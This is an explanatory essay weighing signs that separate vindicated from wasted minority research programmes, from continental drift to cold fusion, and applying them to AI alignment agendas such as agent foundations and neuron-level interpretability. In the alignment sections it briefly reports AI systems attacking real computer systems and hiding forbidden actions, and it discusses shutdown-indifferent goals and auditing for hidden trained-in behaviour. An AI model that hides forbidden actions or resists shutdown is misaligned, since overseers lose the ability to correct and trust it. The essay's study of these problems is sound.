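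| Sign | Drift, 1930 | Ulcers, 1986 | Floods, 1938 | Neural networks, 2005 | Cold fusion, 1994 | Cyc, 2001 | Weber, 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists ridiculed it | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Its founders were outsiders | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Its founders were confident | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It lacked a mechanism | Partly | Partly | No | No | Yes | No | Partly |
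| Unconnected lines of evidence supported it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| Sceptics reproduced its results | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| The effect grew clearer with better instruments | No | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| People from outside the founding circle joined | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Its supporters named a result that would end the work | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | No | No | No |

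Several entries are debatable, and some depend on the date chosen. In 1925, for example, Bretz had no accepted source for his flood water, so his floods would have counted as lacking a mechanism.

### Signs that fail to separate the cases

Ridicule is the sign that supporters of minority programmes mention most. In a 2004 talk published by the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, the Nobel-winning physicist Brian Josephson called cold fusion the modern equivalent of continental drift. He argued that scientists had denounced both ideas without examining the evidence. The US Department of Energy was about to review cold fusion for the second time, and he predicted that reviewers who looked at the research would almost inevitably accept it. Two thirds of the reviewers were not convinced. Scientists had mocked both ideas, but only continental drift turned out to be right, so the mockery did not help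 tell the cases apart.

Being an outsider doesn't distinguish the cases either. Columbia University's *Toward a general theory of pathological science* argues that science often goes wrong when researchers leave their own field without properly learning the new one, and that Pons and Fleischmann should have consulted high-energy physicists. Their gamma-ray evidence supports this. According to Rousseau (1992), in *Case Studies in Pathological Science*, the peak they published was half as wide as the narrowest their detector could resolve, which a nuclear physicist would probably have noticed. But Wegener also made mistakes outside his own subject and his core claim survived them, while Lenat and Weber were insiders.

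All seven programmes had confident founders, so confidence does not distinguish the vindicated programmes from the wasted ones. Confidence may still be needed to persist for a long time, which would explain why all the founders had it.

Not knowing the mechanism is a weaker objection than it sounds, because people often establish that something happens before they know how. Accepted physics counted much more heavily against cold fusion than against continental drift. If the claimed fusion were real, it should have released a deadly quantity of neutrons, and anyone with a detector could check that they were absent. Jeffreys argued that the mantle was too stiff for continents to move, but that depended on how rock behaves over millions of years, which nobody could measure.

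### Signs that may separate them

Support from several unconnected lines of evidence is the sign that best fits the cases. Fano and Macchia give a usable test for a connection between two lines, which is whether learning about one would make the other more likely if the theory were false. If it would, a single rival explanation may account for both.

The credence of 0.81 in continental drift treats ancient climates, similar fossils and matching rocks as three separate lines of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 9. If some rival explanation covers both the fossils and the rocks, only two lines remain and the credence is 0.32. If one rival covers all three, the credence stays at its starting value of 0.05. A land bridge could have let animals cross an ocean, but it could not explain why India had glaciers, so drift had at least two separate lines of evidence by 1930.

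Supporters of cold fusion also seemed to have several lines of evidence, since they reported heat, neutrons and tritium. But these were all supposed to come from the same reaction, so the amounts had to agree. Rousseau notes that the reported heat implied about 100 trillion fusions a second, while the reported neutrons were a billion times too few. Tritium was the strongest remaining evidence, but by June 1990 researchers had shown that it had contaminated the palladium.

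Weber also had a second line of evidence for a while. His coincidences seemed to follow a 24-hour cycle, peaking when the detectors faced the centre of the galaxy, which made other physicists take them more seriously. *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos* points out that the cycle should have lasted 12 hours. The Earth does not block gravitational waves, so waves from the galactic centre would arrive as well from below as from above. The 24-hour pattern later disappeared.

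Reproduction by sceptics was excellent evidence for the bacterial theory, because several people who set out to refute Marshall ended up confirming him. In other cases reproduction came late or was hard to interpret. Sceptics could not check continental drift in 1930, because nobody had instruments that could detect it. Messinger and colleagues report that in October 1989, seven months after the cold fusion announcement, the two chairmen of a workshop attended by supporters and sceptics said that artefacts and errors could not explain the effects. A reader of the next day's newspapers could reasonably have thought that cold fusion was recovering. The evidence against it was that sceptics still had no procedure that worked for them.

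Even a successful blind test can mislead. In the 1930s Fred Allison of Alabama claimed to identify chemicals in extremely weak solutions by watching for tiny delays in a light signal, and hundreds of papers discussed the method. A university's staff gave him twenty or thirty secretly labelled solutions, and he identified them all. Wendell Latimer, a chemist who visited Allison, won a ten-dollar bet that the method had some merit and published a discovery made with it. Latimer could never repeat the experiment afterwards, and chemists dropped the method.

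Better instruments should make a real effect clearer. A silver stain and then a longer incubation made the stomach bacteria easier to find. The claimed cold fusion effect instead became less clear, and this continued long after 1994. David Ball (2019), in *Google Funds Cold Fusion Research; Results Still Negative*, reports that none of the 420 samples in Google's programme gave out more energy than it took in. But this sign can take decades to appear. The giant ripples in the scablands became obvious only with the maps and photographs of the 1950s.

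New recruits are a weaker sign, because cold fusion attracted many capable ones. How they work together may be more informative. Bettencourt and Kaiser (2015), in *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition*, counted the authors *N* in a field and the co-authorship links *E* between them as the field grew, and found that

*E* = *A* × *N*^α

where *A* and α are constants for each field. If α is 1.2 and the number of authors grows tenfold, the number of links grows about sixteenfold, so the average author has 58 per cent more links. If α is 1, the average stays the same however many people join. Virtually every field they studied had an α above 1, and most fell between 1.05 and 1.38. Only cold fusion had one consistent with 1.

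In most fields, separate groups merge until a chain of joint papers connects nearly every author to every other. *Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity* (2018) finds the same merging in 189,000 articles across many fields. The cold fusion researchers stayed in separate clusters, which fits McKubre's complaint that they rarely repeated one another's experiments. But merging shows only that people share methods and questions. String theory has one of the highest α values, 1.36, yet no experiment has confirmed it.

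Only Bretz clearly named an observation that would have refuted him. Wegener expected astronomers to detect Greenland's movement, and Warren and Marshall expected that ulcers would not return once the bacteria were gone, but neither prediction committed them to stopping if it failed. Lenat named dates, and when one passed he set a later one. Most of the vindicated researchers never said what would make them stop, so failing to say it is only weak evidence against a programme. Saying it is still a practical step, because a researcher can do it on her own, whereas she cannot make sceptics reproduce her results.

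### Langmuir's six symptoms

The best-known list of warning signs comes from Irving Langmuir, an American chemist who won a Nobel Prize in 1932. He presented it in a talk in December 1953, which a colleague later transcribed from a recording (Langmuir 1968, *Pathological Science*). He called his subject "the science of things that aren't so".

One of Langmuir's examples came from his visit in 1929 to a laboratory at Columbia University. A physicist named Barnes sat in the dark counting faint flashes on a screen, and found that the count changed sharply when a voltage was right to a hundredth of a volt. Langmuir quietly asked the assistant to set the wrong voltage, and Barnes's counts no longer had any relation to the voltage. Langmuir was sure that Barnes was honest. He drew six symptoms from this and similar cases.

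**One warning sign is that a barely detectable cause produces the largest effect, and a stronger cause does not increase it.** In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot believed that bricks left in the sun gave off a new kind of ray, yet ten bricks had no more effect than one. Cold fusion fits loosely, since some cells gave heat while apparently identical ones gave none. So does the theory that bacteria cause ulcers, since most people who carry the bacteria never get one. In *Second Opinions on 'Pathological Science'*, a letter to *Physics Today*, Cooper (1990) calls this the only symptom with real diagnostic use. But he points out that it would also cast suspicion on Galileo's inclined-plane experiments, in which a ball's weight did not affect how fast it rolled.

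**The effect is close to the limit of detection, or shows up only in the statistics of many measurements.** This sign fits Weber's results and the neutrons reported in cold fusion, but not the main claim of Pons and Fleischmann, who reported up to four and a half times as much heat as the energy they put in. It would have counted against LIGO's discovery of gravitational waves, which depended on far smaller changes in length than Weber could measure. Cooper answers that a faint effect gives bias an opportunity, which blind judging removes. Warren and Marshall took this precaution by having a second pathologist grade samples without knowing Warren's grades.

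**Supporters claim great accuracy.** For example, Barnes's assistant read hundredths of a volt from a scale that ran to a thousand volts. None of the seven programmes clearly shows this symptom, so it doesn't help separate the failures from the successes.

**Supporters propose fantastic theories contrary to experience.** This sign counts against cold fusion, with its unknown nuclear process, and Weber's later theory of neutrinos. It would also have counted against continental drift and the floods, and probably the ulcer bacteria, since doctors believed that bacteria could not survive in the stomach. Cooper observes that Langmuir's own example was poor. Langmuir had mocked the idea that an electron could be captured where only its wave was present, which Cooper thinks was a plain description of quantum tunnelling.

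**Supporters meet criticism with improvised excuses.** Supporters of all three unsuccessful programmes did this. When physicists spent more than five weeks in Pons's own laboratory and found no fusion products, Pons suggested they should have searched harder. But the geologists who rejected continental drift made up isthmuses to explain the fossils, so the majority can do this too.

A better sign is whether an excuse can be tested. Weber offered a testable one when he suggested that a gravitational wave might release energy already stored in his cylinder, making the detector more sensitive than anyone supposed. Drever's group checked this by feeding in pulses too small to detect. None became detectable in two months, so the hypothesis was false.

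**The ratio of supporters to critics rises to about 50 per cent and then falls to oblivion.** Nobody can apply this sign until the fall is complete. In 2005 neural networks seemed to fit it well, because they had been fashionable for ten years and then lost most of their following. Ackermann (2006), in *Indicators of Failed Information Epidemics in the Scientific Journal Literature*, looks for a similar pattern in publications, including a rapid rise and fall in the numbers of papers and authors, and applies these indicators to cold fusion and to polywater, a supposed new form of water. Because both cases were failures, they cannot show how often successful subjects go through the same rise and fall.

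Fitting Langmuir's list is therefore a reason to examine an experiment closely, but a poor basis for a verdict. Cooper thought critics could have attached the label to every controversial experiment he could think of, however it ended. Langmuir himself seems to have used the list to reach a verdict. In another of the letters, K. Ramakrishna Rao, the director of a parapsychology institute, quotes him as saying in 1938 that he could find nothing wrong with certain experiments on extrasensory perception but that they had "all the indications of being wrong". He may well have been right about extrasensory perception, but nobody could have checked his reasoning.

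Rousseau reduces the six symptoms to two, a weak effect and a readiness to disregard accepted theory. He thinks a third is the most important, that the investigators avoid the experiment that could settle the question. He had helped end the polywater affair. After a game of handball, he wrung the sweat from his T-shirt and found that its infrared spectrum looked strikingly like polywater's. The supposed new substance was contamination, and nearly all research on it stopped once he published.

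Rousseau writes that Fleischmann and Pons reported only on cells filled with heavy water. The obvious check was a control with ordinary water, which contains almost no deuterium. Cyc also fits this pattern of avoiding an obvious test, since Cycorp kept it out of public tests. Weber does not, because he published data that answered one of his critics' main accusations. None of the vindicated programmes clearly fits, which makes this a better sign than any of Langmuir's. But Rousseau proposed it after he had made up his mind about his cases.

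### How much a sign should change the odds

How much a sign changes the odds of vindication depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often it appears in vindicated programmes than in wasted ones. Suppose 2 per cent of programmes are vindicated and a sign has a likelihood ratio of 10. The odds of vindication start at 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. Multiplying by 10 gives odds of 10 to 49, which is a probability of 10/59, or about 17 per cent.

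The same calculation is easier to follow with whole numbers of programmes. Of 1,000 programmes, 20 are right and 980 are wrong. If the sign appears in 60 per cent of the right ones and 6 per cent of the wrong ones, then 12 right programmes and about 59 wrong ones have it. A researcher who finds the sign in her own programme therefore has one of about 71 such programmes, of which 12 are right. If she looks for the sign and doesn't find it, the chance that her programme is right falls from 2 per cent to about 0.9 per cent.

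The ratio of 10 is invented, and so is any other ratio taken from these seven cases. Unconnected lines of evidence clearly supported three of the four vindicated programmes and none of the other three, so the raw ratio is infinite, which is absurd. A common remedy for tiny samples is to add to each group one imaginary case with the sign and one without it. This gives 4 out of 6 against 1 out of 5, a ratio of about 3.3, which raises a 2 per cent base rate to only 6.4 per cent.

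The invented researcher in the first section should continue for another year only if her credence is above about 6.7 per cent, which it would be with a ratio of 10 but not with a ratio of 3.3. The cases also cannot exclude a ratio close to 1. Even if 63 per cent of all unsuccessful programmes had the sign, there would still be a 5 per cent chance that none of the three in the sample had it.

The likelihood ratios of several signs can be multiplied together only if the signs are independent. Two independent signs with a ratio of 10 each would raise a probability of 2 per cent to 67 per cent. But replication by sceptics and the gaining of recruits overlap, since sceptics who reproduce a result often become recruits. Counting both exaggerates the evidence, as does counting fossils and matching rocks separately.

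### Whether persistence caused the success

The ulcer case is the clearest test of whether an idea dies without stubborn defenders, because hardly anyone defended the bacterial theory for decades before 1979. A group of believers might have found the bacteria sooner, but the decisive evidence came from newcomers who had fresh tissue samples from the endoscope and a good stain. Warren and Marshall's own persistence after 1979 probably did bring the treatment sooner, because they pushed for the trials and helped to run them.

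Newcomers with new instruments also settled continental drift. The Navy had its own reasons for mapping the sea floor, and researchers would have dated magnetic reversals without Wegener's theory. Du Toit, Holmes and Carey helped by keeping the idea respectable in some places. But if du Toit and Holmes had given up in 1930 and Carey had never taken up the idea, the magnetic stripes on the sea floor would still have been there to find, and geologists would probably have accepted moving continents a few years later than they did.

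Opinion began to turn in Bretz's favour during his long absence from the scablands, after Pardee described the giant ripples in 1940. Bretz did not have to be there, but his published papers were essential, because without them Pardee's audience could not have connected the emptied lake with the scablands. His return in 1952 then helped to finish the argument.

The case for persistence is strongest for neural networks. Every entrant in the 2012 ImageNet contest had the same photographs, and anyone could buy the processors, but the winners had spent years learning how to train such networks. Someone else would probably have succeeded eventually, since several people had discovered backpropagation independently, but few people knew how to make large networks work. A field loses that kind of skill when people stop practicing it, even if the ideas survive in print.

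In these cases persistence seems to have brought success forward by a few years, or perhaps a decade or two. That time can matter a great deal, since ulcer patients had unnecessary operations during the delay. This is a smaller claim than the usual one, that a lone believer saved the truth from disappearing. Fleischmann, Lenat and Weber also persisted, but persistence could not make a false claim succeed. These seven cases cannot settle how much persistence contributed, because they include nobody who gave up.

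### Signs chosen in hindsight

Anyone who knows which programmes succeeded can find something the successes had in common. A reader who knows that the continents move can easily see three unconnected lines of evidence for drift, but might have dismissed them as coincidences in 1930. The people who choose the signs also choose the dates and decide what counts as "partly".

A sign could also separate the successes from the failures by chance. Suppose all nine signs were worthless, and a coin toss decided whether each one appeared in each programme. The chance that a given sign would be present in the successes and absent from the failures, with at most one exception among the seven programmes, is 8 in 128, or about 6 per cent. The chance that at least one of the nine would do this well is about 44 per cent. People who discuss these cases have considered many more than nine signs and usually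 mention only the ones that worked.

A fair test would start with a written list of signs and exact rules for recognising them. It would also need programmes chosen without regard to how famous they became, such as the old grant applications suggested in the previous section for estimating a base rate. Raters would look for the signs using only documents from, say, the first ten years of each programme, with names removed. They should not know the outcome, which rules out Wegener and most other commonly discussed cases. Other raters, who had not seen the list of signs, would decide how each programme ended.

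Measuring a likelihood ratio takes less work than measuring a base rate, because it requires only knowing how often a sign appears among successes and among failures. If 1,000 old programmes included 20 successes, researchers could check all 20 and a random 200 of the failures for the sign. They would have to draw the failures from the full list, not just from those people remember. The result would still be rough, because if 12 of the 20 successes had the sign, its true frequency among successes could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 81 per cent.

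## Alignment agendas held by a minority of researchers

Nobody keeps an official count of what alignment researchers work on, so identifying the minority agendas takes some inference. The researcher Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety, twice as many as in 2022. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, has given more than 205 million dollars since January 2024 to groups working on the arrival of very powerful AI. (The foundation is also Transformer's main funder.) Neither figure shows how the field divides among agendas.

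Teams' statements about their own priorities are more informative. Most teams now study existing AI systems. They train language models to behave as intended, test them for bad behaviour and look for ways to catch it. Even research that began with longer-term aims has moved this way. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network, and the team at the AI company Anthropic long aimed to understand networks completely by taking them apart. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team now prefers work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitoring only what a model writes may miss more. Another is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and researchers need to find out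 why. Google DeepMind had already pulled back from some of its interpretability work by late 2025.

Researchers can work on mainstream alignment agendas without believing in them. In one poll of alignment researchers, most said they did not expect the established approaches to solve the core problems in time. The pollsters were recruiting researchers with unorthodox ideas, so they had a reason to stress this result. But if the result is even roughly right, most researchers doubt the mainstream agendas too, so an agenda is clearly in the minority only if few people work on it and most other researchers also doubt its premise.

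### Agent foundations

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of idealised agents, which are decision-makers with exactly specified goals and reasoning. It began at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded under another name about 25 years ago. MIRI published the agenda in 2014. Its core claim is that people need a theory of what it means for a machine to reason well about itself and the world that contains it before they can reliably align an AI far more capable than they are.

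Nate Soares, who led MIRI for several years, explained the idea with chess. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described how a machine with unlimited computing power could play perfectly. No such machine could exist, but people now knew what they were trying to approximate, and in 1997 a computer beat the world champion. Soares argued that alignment still lacked an equivalent of Shannon's description, because even with unlimited computing power nobody knew how to write a program that would reliably pursue a chosen goal in the real world.

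The agenda has produced real theorems. One concerns an AI that reasons by formal proof and wants to build a successor that reasons the same way. Before switching the successor on, it would like to know that whatever the successor proves is true. If □φ means "φ is provable", it needs

□φ → φ

for every statement φ. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that if a system of this kind proves □φ → φ, it also proves φ. A system that trusted its own proofs about every statement could therefore prove every statement, including false ones. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this obstacle to self-trust in 2013.

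The following year six researchers used the same theorem to get a welcome result about the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code, and each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. The programs will cooperate, even though the condition looks circular. Let φ be the statement that both cooperate. If φ is provable, each program will find a proof that the other cooperates, so both will cooperate. This reasoning can be formalized in the system the programs use for their proofs, so the system proves □φ → φ, where □φ means that φ is provable. By Löb's theorem, it therefore proves φ.

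MIRI's best-known result, from 2016, is an algorithm called logical induction. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, so it cannot assign a 10 per cent probability to some uncomputed digit of pi being a 7. The algorithm treats probabilities as prices in a market, where a share in a statement pays 1 if the statement is proved. It sets the prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited sum. These prices have many of the properties one would want from a reasoner who learns mathematics gradually, but the algorithm is far too slow to use.

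Outsiders were divided over MIRI's research. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, although the technical reviewers it consulted had strong reservations about the work. A year later it gave $3.75 million over three years, partly because a machine learning researcher from outside MIRI thought highly of the paper on logical induction.

In 2017 MIRI started a different line of research, closer to engineering, and kept most of it private. At the end of 2020 it announced that this effort had largely failed, because neither Yudkowsky nor Soares had enough hope in it to continue. The announcement concerned only this newer work, though people sometimes take it as an admission that agent foundations failed. Agent foundations lost priority in January 2024, when MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. Its leaders thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed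 in time unless governments halted the development of more powerful AI. Later that year MIRI parted ways with its agent foundations team.

Neither Lenat nor Weber ever admitted as much about his own programme. But Yudkowsky and Soares did not give up their core claim that people need to understand such systems far better before building them. They stopped because they believed time had run out. Sciama abandoned the steady-state universe because data contradicted it, but no comparable data persuaded MIRI. MIRI's decision to stop is therefore better evidence of its forecast of AI progress than of whether the theory is possible.

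A few people continue the work. Vanessa Kosoy is building a theory of agents on the mathematics of machine learning, and John Wentworth studies when different minds will arrive at the same concepts. Alex Altair, who recently set up a team called Dovetail, told Transformer that it was much easier to take on somebody he already knew than to vet a stranger from the internet. That is understandable in a small field, but it means the people best placed to judge the work tend to be friends of those who do it. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, found similar habits across AI safety. When he asked researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual places, one answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

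Many machine learning researchers object to the starting point. *Transformer* lists the idea that AIs will be "rational agents" among the unsubstantiated claims historically endorsed by LessWrong, an online forum where much of this work appears. Today's language models learned from text, and nobody wrote down a goal or a decision rule for them. Supporters answer that the theory is about more capable systems, which will have to pursue goals more consistently to be useful. Experiments on present models can make either position more plausible but can't settle the dispute.

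AI systems proved many long-open theorems in 2026, but none of the best-known results solves a problem from agent foundations, even though the agenda is mathematical. Those results answer questions that mathematicians had already stated exactly, whereas in agent foundations the statement is usually the hard part. In a 2015 paper, for instance, MIRI's researchers looked for a goal that would leave an AI willing to be switched off, without giving it a motive to press the switch itself or to keep people away from it. Every formula they tried had a flaw. An AI prover cannot supply the right formula, but it could find the flaw in a wrong one within hours, and a researcher could then try hundreds of definitions instead of a handful.

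Agent foundations is so far unresolved. It has produced some theorems that logicians and decision theorists can use, so "wasted" would be too harsh even if its core claim is wrong. But in 12 years nobody has used its results to make an AI system safer, and no former opponent has come to rely on its core claim.

### Whether single neurons make sense

The dispute about neurons is much younger, and people can test it on models that anyone can download. Most of a language model's neurons sit in layers called MLP layers. For each token (a word or piece of a word) that the model reads, a neuron computes a number *a*, its activation, and adds

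*a* × **w**

to a running total that all the layers share, called the residual stream. The list of numbers **w** is fixed once training ends. A neuron can therefore push the total in one direction only, or in exactly the opposite direction when *a* is negative. Researchers call the two signs the neuron's poles and often study them separately.

The standard view has been that single neurons are the wrong thing to study. Anthropic (2023) explained that many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs, such as one in the image model Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The favoured explanation was superposition. A space with 1,000 dimensions can hold only 1,000 directions at exact right angles to one another, but vastly more at nearly right angles. A network with more concepts than neurons could therefore give each concept its own nearly perpendicular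 direction, spread over many neurons, and each neuron would then help represent an arbitrary set of concepts.

Some researchers study a neural network by training a second one, called a sparse autoencoder, to represent the first network's activity as a sum of a few features from a very long list. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) still described these autoencoders as a valuable tool.

Nick Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped establish the standard view. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found the circuit that introduced the idea of superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. At OpenAI he started a project that used a language model to explain neurons automatically, and in 2023 about 1.7 per cent of them counted as interpretable by the project's most generous measure. In October 2026 Cammarata argued in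 *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and the rest of the field had misread the evidence.

He gives three kinds of evidence. He re-examined the car circuit and found that no later neuron reads the combination in which the car was supposed to be hidden. He knows of no second published circuit of this kind. He also concluded that the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape found in both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

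He also retrained Inception v1, in which almost none of the last layer's neurons had been easy to interpret. He kept the size and training data the same but made architectural changes that later designers had introduced to help deep layers learn. In the retrained model, 99 to 100 per cent of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition were at work, single neurons in the small versions should have responded to unrelated things. Instead, they responded to broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car.

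For language models, his evidence is a preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B. He estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main function, another 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. He thinks most of the apparent mixtures arise as a neuron's function expands during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final list of inputs would think they were unrelated.

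Cammarata acknowledges that the 90 per cent figure depends on how weak an activation one counts and what one considers a single thing. He included a number because early readers felt lost without one.

Other researchers had reached related results before him. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as autoencoders do, meaning that one needs to look at no more neurons at a time than autoencoder features.

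In November Goodfire published a technical companion to the essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only some of its groups of neurons. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations in those groups to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron. Given the description, another model could tell passages that make the neuron fire from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, since a description as vague as "ships" would separate most passages about the *Titanic* from random text. More impressively, the agents used the descriptions to write passages that made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues also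 say that some neurons do mix unrelated things.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), at Anthropic, then studied what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving a neuron's output to another layer. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of sampled cases, and its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts were spread over many neurons, as others had found, but those neurons mostly stood for concepts related to the fact.

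One of their examples shows what the two sides disagree about. A neuron in the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on text about the Gospel writer John. In both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John", so it has a single function if classified by its output, but looks like a mixture if classified by its inputs. The estimates of 1.7 per cent and 90 per cent differ partly because the models differ and the tools improved, and partly because the two sides define a neuron's function differently.

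### Objections to the neuron view

According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University told MIT Technology Review that the essay was little more than a hunch. This was a reasonable complaint in October, before the two technical papers appeared. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton and Cammarata could both be right, because someone can know what each part of a machine does without knowing how the parts together produce a particular decision.

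The most detailed objection so far tests Goodfire's claim that few neurons matter at a time. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allows the same 2.9 per cent rise in error and measures how many neurons each of 23 open models needs to keep for a token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed falls from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so it needs about 20 times as many. The other families without a mixture of experts follow the same pattern.

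| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

This may simply mean that a larger model uses more neurons that each make sense, so it does not show that the neurons are muddled. It does show how much work remains. If 2 to 4 per cent of the largest Gemma model's neurons could not be explained, as Cammarata estimates for Qwen3-32B, about 6,000 to 11,000 unexplained neurons would contribute to every token. inneratom-ai also found that, when a group of neurons that is always switched on is counted, the model Goodfire tested keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, rather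 than 7.8 per cent.

Another worry is the text on which people test the neurons. Researchers took up interpretability partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations nobody had thought of. testingthewaters (2026) recalls this purpose in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* and argues that the choice of data matters a great deal. A description that fits a neuron on ordinary web pages may miss what it does in a rare and dangerous case. The post also notes that nobody outside the leading companies can check whether the findings hold for those companies' unpublished designs, though some findings probably do.

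Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. She argues that compression everywhere would cause too much interference, and that the residual stream needs it much more. If she is right, the neurons may be readable even though the residual stream they communicate through is not.

The practical results are mixed too. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that chosen neurons steer behaviour in open models about as well as trained methods. The neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor look for hidden behaviour trained into a model.

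Cammarata was not a typical stubborn scientist, since he belonged to the majority until his own experiments changed his mind. The stubborn researchers were those who kept studying neurons after most of the field had moved to autoencoders, and Tigges and colleagues cite about half a dozen such papers. Their position improved more in six weeks of 2026 than Wegener's did in his lifetime, but nobody outside Goodfire has tested the 90 per cent figure. inneratom-ai plans to do so with a labelling study, and confirmation from these critics would be stronger evidence than another result from Goodfire. Meanwhile, Anthropic's team has moved away from seeking a complete understanding of networks, which readable neurons would make easier.

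### How alignment writers use the historical cases

People with unusual alignment ideas often cite the history of science. One essay on LessWrong builds on the saying, usually credited to the physicist Max Planck, that science advances one funeral at a time. It lists eight scientists who turned out to be right after their colleagues rejected them, among them Wegener, Marshall and Katalin Karikó, whose work led to the mRNA vaccines against Covid-19. It concludes that the alignment ideas that prove most important will come from people who pursued what at first sounded ridiculous, and it invites readers with a "crazy hunch" to get in touch.

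Like Beaty's list, it leaves out everyone whose hunch failed. Some details are also wrong. Geologists accepted plate tectonics in the late 1960s, not the 1950s, and microbiologists were already listening to Marshall when he drank the bacteria.

Readers pointed out some of these problems. One had followed many exciting claims that experts dismissed, including faster-than-light neutrinos and a room-temperature superconductor, and said that most had been false. Another cited a paper that disputes Planck's saying. A defender of the essay replied that this paper looked only at successful changes of theory and so might suffer from survivorship bias. That criticism is fair and applies equally to the essay's eight scientists.

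Other alignment researchers draw the opposite lesson from a lack of support. In 2023 Soares complained that alignment researchers with their own vision do not "stack", meaning that each goes off in a separate direction and adding people does not speed anything up. One reader replied that a direction somebody has pursued for years without getting anyone else on board may well be unproductive, since promising directions gather people over time. The reader cited mechanistic interpretability (which tries to reverse-engineer networks) and scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI systems that outperform them) as directions that several groups had taken up.

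The reply claimed only that a lack of recruits has "some explanatory power", which seems right. Suppose 80 per cent of hopeless directions and 40 per cent of good ones attract nobody in five years. Having no recruits after five years then halves the odds that a direction is good, so a credence of 10 per cent falls to about 5 per cent. That drop matters, but it should not end an inexpensive project.

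Researchers also join an agenda for reasons that have little to do with its merit. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has blamed the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability on the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grant-makers close to them. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, two researchers who study language models, joked in 2024 that students need advisers, funders need people to fund, and "there is free pizza". Within two years, two of the field's best-known teams had moved some of their effort elsewhere, so the reply's example of a direction gaining momentum now looks weaker.

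### AI risk as a former fringe view

The field of alignment itself grew out of a minority claim that very capable AI systems could escape human control and cause a catastrophe, perhaps human extinction. Yudkowsky argued this in the early 2000s, and in 2003 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published a thought experiment about an AI that destroys everything to make paperclips. In 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded a research centre on the problem at Berkeley.

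Scott Alexander, who checked the list of ridiculed discoverers, had been among those who believed they were right about AI risk and the experts were wrong. When he looked into it, he found that many prominent researchers shared the worry and that there was no consensus against it. By 2017, people from MIT and Harvard were voicing their concern at a conference. He estimated that the idea gained partial acceptance about ten years after Bostrom first wrote about it extensively. He argued that a field that can accept such an insane-sounding idea so quickly is not run by reactionaries.

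Others remember acceptance taking longer. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed the subject as "very fringe". Saphra compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone recruiting for a religion. Alexander was describing prominent sympathisers, while Krueger was describing ordinary professors, who came round later. By about 2025 Saphra was calling AI safety a "super hot topic" among students, and applications to a leading training programme for alignment researchers had grown about twentyfold in three years.

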